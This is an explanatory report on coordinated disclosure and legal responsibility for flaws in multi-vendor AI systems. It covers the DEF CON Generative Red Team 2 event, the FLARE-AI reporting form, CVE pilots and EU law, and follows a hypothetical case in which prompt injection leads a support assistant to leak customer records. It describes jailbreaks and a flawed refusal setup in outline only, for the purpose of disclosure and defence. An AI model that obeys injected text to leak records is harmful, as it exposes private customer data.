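Security researchers have long reported software flaws privately to the maker before publishing them. In February 2024 Cattell and Ghosh proposed a version of this practice for machine learning, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It would also cover problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as bias.

In one proposal, the maker writes a document describing what the complete system is for and which known problems the maker doesn't intend to fix soon. A flaw is any behaviour that violates that document, so the same behaviour could be a flaw in one product and acceptable in another. For example, the maker of a language model could warn that the model may produce hate speech, while a developer who adds a filter promises that the whole system won't. A researcher would submit examples of the bad behaviour to the vendor and could appeal to an independent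 panel if the vendor rejected them.

This is close to the broken-promise test, except that someone other than the vendor judges. It would work well against the supplier in variant C, which documented exactly what its tool would do. But the panel would settle disputes between a researcher and one vendor, and Cattell and Ghosh don't explain how it would divide a repair among several vendors that blame one another.

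### The trial at Generative Red Team 2

On the website of AI Village, a volunteer group that organises events at the DEF CON hacking conference, Cattell acknowledged that the process was untested. The group tested parts of it in August 2024 at an event called Generative Red Team 2. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

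A single bad answer doesn't prove much about a model that everyone expects to make mistakes, so AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* asked for a representative set of examples showing a tendency. Most early reports contained only individual failures. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, after half a day the judges raised the main reward tenfold to $500 and added a $50 reward for a single valid prompt. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for individual jailbreaks.

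That standard of evidence makes sense for a model but could delay a report of a combined exploit. One leaked record is enough to show that the lookup tool lacks its promised check, even if the model rarely makes the wrong request. A vendor that first asked for hundreds of successful injections would be measuring how often the model fails, when the missing check is in the tool.

The organisers also found a mistake in how two components were connected. OLMo ran alongside WildGuard, a separate model that detects harmful requests and replies. When WildGuard detected one, the event's software asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than returning a fixed refusal. OLMo could still comply, which made jailbreaks easier. The judges discovered this setting only while processing reports, and participants couldn't see it. The organisers could have repaired the connection without retraining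 either model, but someone who blamed OLMo or WildGuard alone would have missed it.

McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation has to describe how the whole system performs. Many of the immediate repairs were changes to documentation. For example, one participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the judges changed the model's documentation to exclude that use. The researchers also expected the reports to improve later versions of both models.

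Such a change can warn developers who would otherwise use the model for legal advice, but it does not alter the model's behaviour. In variant C, the equivalent would be for the supplier to delete its promise about customers' records. The documentation would then be accurate, but the leak would continue, and every application developer would have to write its own check.

The event couldn't show how rival companies would share a repair. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, so they were less independent than the panel that Cattell and Ghosh had proposed. The judges also sat in the same room as the participants and could explain what was missing from a report. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without this direct contact.

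### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several companies

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how reports reach the people who need them. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's security programme to 53 for MITRE ATLAS. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Researchers whose findings affected several companies often had to enter much the same information into several forms.

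FLARE-AI replaces these with one form that accepts any kind of AI flaw. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the normal process ends and they are referred to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30, including steps to reproduce the flaw, likely causes and plans for publication. Reporters who don't know which model is involved can choose "unknown".

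The reporter can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of AI developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI adds that model's developer and other relevant organisations to the list of recipients. The reports are machine-readable, so a recipient can import the details into its own system. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

We don't yet know how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the problems these researchers pointed out, such as unclear terms. But they have not measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, helps recipients sort them faster or improves coordination. They also leave for future work flaws in the AI supply chain, including those that spread through dependencies between services. Many combined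 exploits fall into this category.

### Can everyone hear about a flaw before anyone accepts blame?

FLARE-AI doesn't require the reporter to decide who is at fault, which is an advantage over sending the report to a single vendor. The model provider, a coordinator such as CERT/CC and any other company the reporter selects can start investigating at the same time. If the provider turns out not to be responsible, nobody has spent weeks waiting for its answer.

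However, FLARE-AI can notify only the companies that someone has identified, and in variant C the researcher may not know who developed the application or supplied the tool. CERT/CC might have to ask the retailer for the name of the assistant's developer, then ask the developer who supplied the tool. FLARE-AI could start this search sooner but couldn't carry it out.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) suggest reaching some of the companies unknown to the researcher by letting recipients subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would get every report about Llama 3.3. An application developer could subscribe to the tag for the model it uses and receive the report about variant C, even if the researcher had never heard of the developer. The tool's supplier would still not get the report unless someone tagged the tool.

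Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. Current reporting systems have different rules on sharing and publication, so one recipient might publish details while the supplier is still working on the repair. The FLARE-AI form includes a question about the reporter's publication plans, but recipients don't have to follow them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse the distribution system. For variant C, it would be safer to send the full attack only to the companies that might need to change something, and a general warning to everyone else.

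### Shared blame and separate duties

If several companies share the blame, each may wait for the others to act. *Policy Pulse* describes a similar problem with services that run across several cloud providers, where reports fail because "nobody owns the whole path" and the logs are in different systems. Sending a report to every company could make this worse, because each may assume that another is already working on it.

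But one CVE ID can carry different instructions for different companies. The CVE Program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot* lets downstream suppliers add their own product's status to an upstream record. It used the official CVE List from April to July 2026, and its participants included Microsoft, Red Hat and Siemens, which had lobbied for the idea.

For variant C, the record would name the lookup tool and its repaired version. One application developer could add that its assistant was affected and tell clients when it had installed the update. Another could add that its assistant was safe because its own code already checked the names. A scanner that read these additions could avoid raising a false alarm about the second assistant, although the CVE Program calls this a big assumption and has asked scanner makers whether it is true. A supplier that disputes whether the flaw is a vulnerability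 at all still has to use the formal dispute process, not an addition.

The pilot's rules don't fully suit combined exploits. A supplier can add information only about products that use or depend on the product named in the record. The assistant depends on both the lookup tool and the model, but the model doesn't depend on the lookup tool, so the model's provider couldn't add its own repair to the tool's record. The provider would need a separate record for the model, which it may refuse to accept. The pilot was also open only to suppliers that are CNAs, which rules out many small application developers.

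Even so, separate duties are a good answer to the objection as long as one company must fix the vulnerability. In variant C that should be the tool's supplier, because its repair works every time, whatever the model does. The application developer should block mismatched requests until it can install the repair. The model provider should use the attack to test and train its models, but nobody should delay the repair to wait for the results.

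Even if the retailer isn't at fault, it also has to check the logs for records that the assistant has already given to the wrong person, because the other companies' repairs won't get those back.

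## Which maker does European law hold responsible?

The CVE rules and vendors' own policies leave companies a lot of freedom to say that a flaw belongs to somebody else. Three European laws leave them less, and each can put duties on several companies for the same flaw. However, as of early December 2026, most of the provisions that matter for combined exploits don't apply yet.

| Law | What applies now | What comes later |
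|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities | Makers' other duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | No products yet | Products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system |

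In May 2026, a correction brought the liability directive's start forward by a day. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus didn't amend the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. A component that a company sells separately is a product in its own right. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. In variant C of the support assistant, where the lookup tool lacks its promised check, the supplier and the application developer are both manufacturers if each sells software for others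 to install.

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The word "susceptibility" would make it harder for a model provider to argue, as NVIDIA does, that openness to injection is only a statistical property. The provider might have a stronger argument under the definition of software, which refers to "computer code", because a model's weights are numbers and aren't obviously code. The CVE rules leave much the same question open.

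Coverage also depends on how each part reaches customers:

| How the part reaches customers | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier sells the lookup tool for developers to install | Yes |
| The supplier gives the tool away as open-source software and makes no money from it | No, but a developer who builds it into a commercial product has to check it and handle its flaws |
| The developer sells an app and runs server software that the app needs | Yes, both parts |
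| The assistant calls a model on another company's cloud service | Probably not the model |
| The assistant exists only as a web service | Probably not |

The Act covers processing on a remote server only if the product's maker is responsible for the software that does it and the product would lose a function without that processing. A separate directive on network security applies to other cloud services. Many of the most capable models may therefore fall outside the Act because customers reach them through a provider's cloud, while an installable lookup tool sold by a small company falls within it.

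The Act calls an organisation a "steward" if it gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use but isn't the software's manufacturer. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, and regulators can't fine them under the Act. The Linux Foundation, which received the Model Context Protocol from Anthropic, may be a steward.

### Checking and repairing components

From December 2027, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they build other makers' components into their products, including free ones. How much care they need to take depends on the risk. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, suggest four kinds of check:

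- whether the component carries the CE marking, by which its maker indicates that it meets the requirements
- whether it gets regular security updates
- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it
- additional security tests

The lookup tool in variant C could pass the first three, because nobody had found the missing check. The developer would have caught it by requesting one customer's record under another customer's name. Regulators might reasonably expect this test for a tool that opens private records at a language model's request, but the Act doesn't specifically require it.

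A developer that finds the flaw must report it to the tool's supplier and also deal with it in the assistant, so it can't leave its customers exposed while it waits for the supplier to accept blame. If the developer writes a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the supplier. The supplier, as the tool's manufacturer, must handle the vulnerability too. Once it releases a security update, it must publish information about what it fixed, so other developers should be able to learn of the problem.

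These duties last for a support period, normally at least five years. They cover the whole product, including its components, so the developer can't meet them just by showing that someone else wrote the faulty code.

### Reporting attacks that have already begun

The duty to report active attacks is the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act that companies already have to follow. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. A researcher's authorised test doesn't trigger these duties, because they apply only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the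 flaw without the system owner's permission.

If criminals were stealing records in variant C, the supplier and the developer would probably both have to report it once they knew, because the tool lacks the check and is part of the assistant. The model provider would have to report only if the Act covered its model and the model's susceptibility counted as an exploited vulnerability.

A similar duty applies to severe incidents, including those that harm a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data. This duty may be more useful for combined exploits, because it applies even if the manufacturer hasn't identified a vulnerability. A developer that saw records leaking but blamed the model might still have to report the leak within 24 hours.

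Under the Act, reporting a flaw doesn't in itself increase a company's liability, although the flaw can still lead to a claim. As a user of the assistant, the retailer has no duty to report the flaw but can do so voluntarily. If it does, and attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, the response team must inform the manufacturer.

### Who pays for the damage?

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product even if its maker wasn't careless. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Software is a product under the directive. DataGuidance (2024) notes that recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The same recital includes software provided as an online service, so a hosted assistant can be a product under the directive even if the Cyber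 Resilience Act doesn't cover it.

Only three kinds of damage count:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work

A leak isn't on this list, so a customer whose order history reached a stranger couldn't claim compensation for the leak alone. They would probably have to use data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged. A claim under that law would usually start with the retailer, because it decides how to use its customers' data, even though it wrote none of the faulty software.

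Suppose instead that the record contained the customer's new address, the attacker was a violent former partner, and the customer developed a recognised psychological illness. The application developer would be liable if the assistant was defective, and its liability would cover the components it chose to build in. The tool's supplier would also be liable if the check missing from the tool made the assistant defective.

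The two companies' liability is joint and several, so the customer can claim the full amount from either. If a court awarded €50,000, the developer might have to pay all of it and then try to recover some or all from the supplier under national law. The customer wouldn't need to know which part had failed before suing the developer.

If a defect and the attacker's act together caused the damage, the directive would not let either company reduce what it owed because of the attacker's role. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault.

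### Is the model defective too?

The model provider's liability is less certain. The directive counts a digital service as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without it, so a hosted model probably qualifies. But the customer would also have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

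Two provisions would help the provider. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so showing that a competitor's model resists more attacks wouldn't be enough to prove a defect. The maker of a component also escapes liability if it proves that the design of the whole product caused the defect. That second defense would be strong in variant B, where the developer let a model read strangers' messages and open every account. In variant C the provider would more likely blame the tool, since the developer had designed the assistant around a check that should have worked.

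Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the product. The supplier of a tool for language models should expect a model to send the tool bad requests. By the same reasoning, a model provider that advertises its model for use with tools should expect some of those tools to have flaws.

The directive makes claims about complicated technology easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

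The new directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court can have applied it yet. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products. Courts will probably have to decide when an assistant launched before that date, but updated many times since, becomes a new product. They will also apply national laws, which member states must bring into line with the new directive by the same date.

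### The AI Act's agreements with suppliers

The AI Act's strictest requirements for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk, such as systems that help select job applicants. A retailer's support assistant probably isn't high-risk. But suppose the application developer also sells a version that sorts job applications and uses the same lookup tool to open applicants' files. The developer is then the "provider" of a high-risk system, since the Act's definition of "provider" includes makers of AI systems as well as makers of models.

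The developer must give the system an appropriate level of cybersecurity. A summary on the *Article 15* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk mentions measures against poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches. Injected text that leaks an applicant's file seems to fall within this list. The developer has this duty even if the check is missing from the supplier's code. The developer can meet it by satisfying the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, if its declaration of conformity shows that the system reaches the required level of protection.

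Suppliers have a narrower duty. The current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page requires the developer and each supplier of a model, tool or other component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide so that the developer can comply with the AI Act. For the lookup tool, this could include documentation of the promised check and permission to test it. The agreement doesn't have to specify who would pay for a leak.

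The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the list by name and allowed fines for companies that break this rule. The rule exempts suppliers of open-source tools, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. If the lookup tool was open source, its supplier wouldn't need an agreement, but the model provider still would.

These agreements may be hard to arrange. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) points out that a developer that gets a model through another company may have no contract with the model's maker. An agent may also call an outside web service while running, and the service's provider may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the developer about the system. Each of them would then get what it needed from its own suppliers.

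This would be practical, but it would leave out some of the outside services that an agent reads from or acts through. Schnurr also suggests that suppliers could share sensitive information, such as details of security vulnerabilities, with a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the developer. That would work badly in variant C, because the developer needs to know that the check is missing to stop relying on it. He acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't currently provide a separate legal basis for either option. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might benefit from narrower duties.

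Many existing systems may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. If the developer launches the job application system before the requirements take effect, they will apply only if the developer later changes the system's design significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

The AI Act already imposes cybersecurity duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. These providers must carry out adversarial testing and adequately protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on. The duties mainly address large-scale risks from the model and attacks on it, such as theft. They might lead a provider to make its model more resistant to injection, but they probably do not make the provider responsible for a missing check in somebody else's tool. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in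 the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

### What can the companies change by contract?

A contract can't limit what an injured person may claim under the Product Liability Directive. Even if a model provider disclaimed all responsibility in its terms of service, the customer in the example could still sue it. The companies can often agree between themselves who bears the final cost, depending on national law.

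The directive specifically allows the maker of the whole product to agree not to recover compensation from a software supplier that is a small business. If the lookup tool's supplier had such an agreement, the developer could have to pay for the supplier's mistake, although the injured customer could still sue the supplier directly.

The directive also treats a company as a product's manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on the product. A retailer that gave the assistant its own brand could therefore become liable for software it didn't design. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, but it lets the companies divide the provider's duties differently by contract.

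Other duties under the AI Act are harder to transfer. Schnurr thinks suppliers and developers can decide how to cooperate but can't waive the duty to do so. If a customer turns an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system, the customer becomes its provider and the original maker normally has to help. However, the original maker is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should use the assistant that way.

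Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a developer could pay the tool's supplier to investigate and repair flaws in the assistant. The developer would still be the assistant's manufacturer, so regulators could hold it responsible if the supplier didn't do the work.

### When the law and the CVE Record point to different companies

A CVE Record for variant C should name the lookup tool, but that doesn't determine who is legally responsible. The supplier and the developer may both have to report attacks, and both may be liable for the same injury. If the system is high-risk, the developer is responsible for its cybersecurity even though the record names the supplier's product.

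The record could even make the developer's legal position worse. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests checking public vulnerability databases as one form of due diligence. Once the duty applies, a developer that keeps selling assistants with the unrepaired tool after the record appears will struggle to argue that it took enough care.
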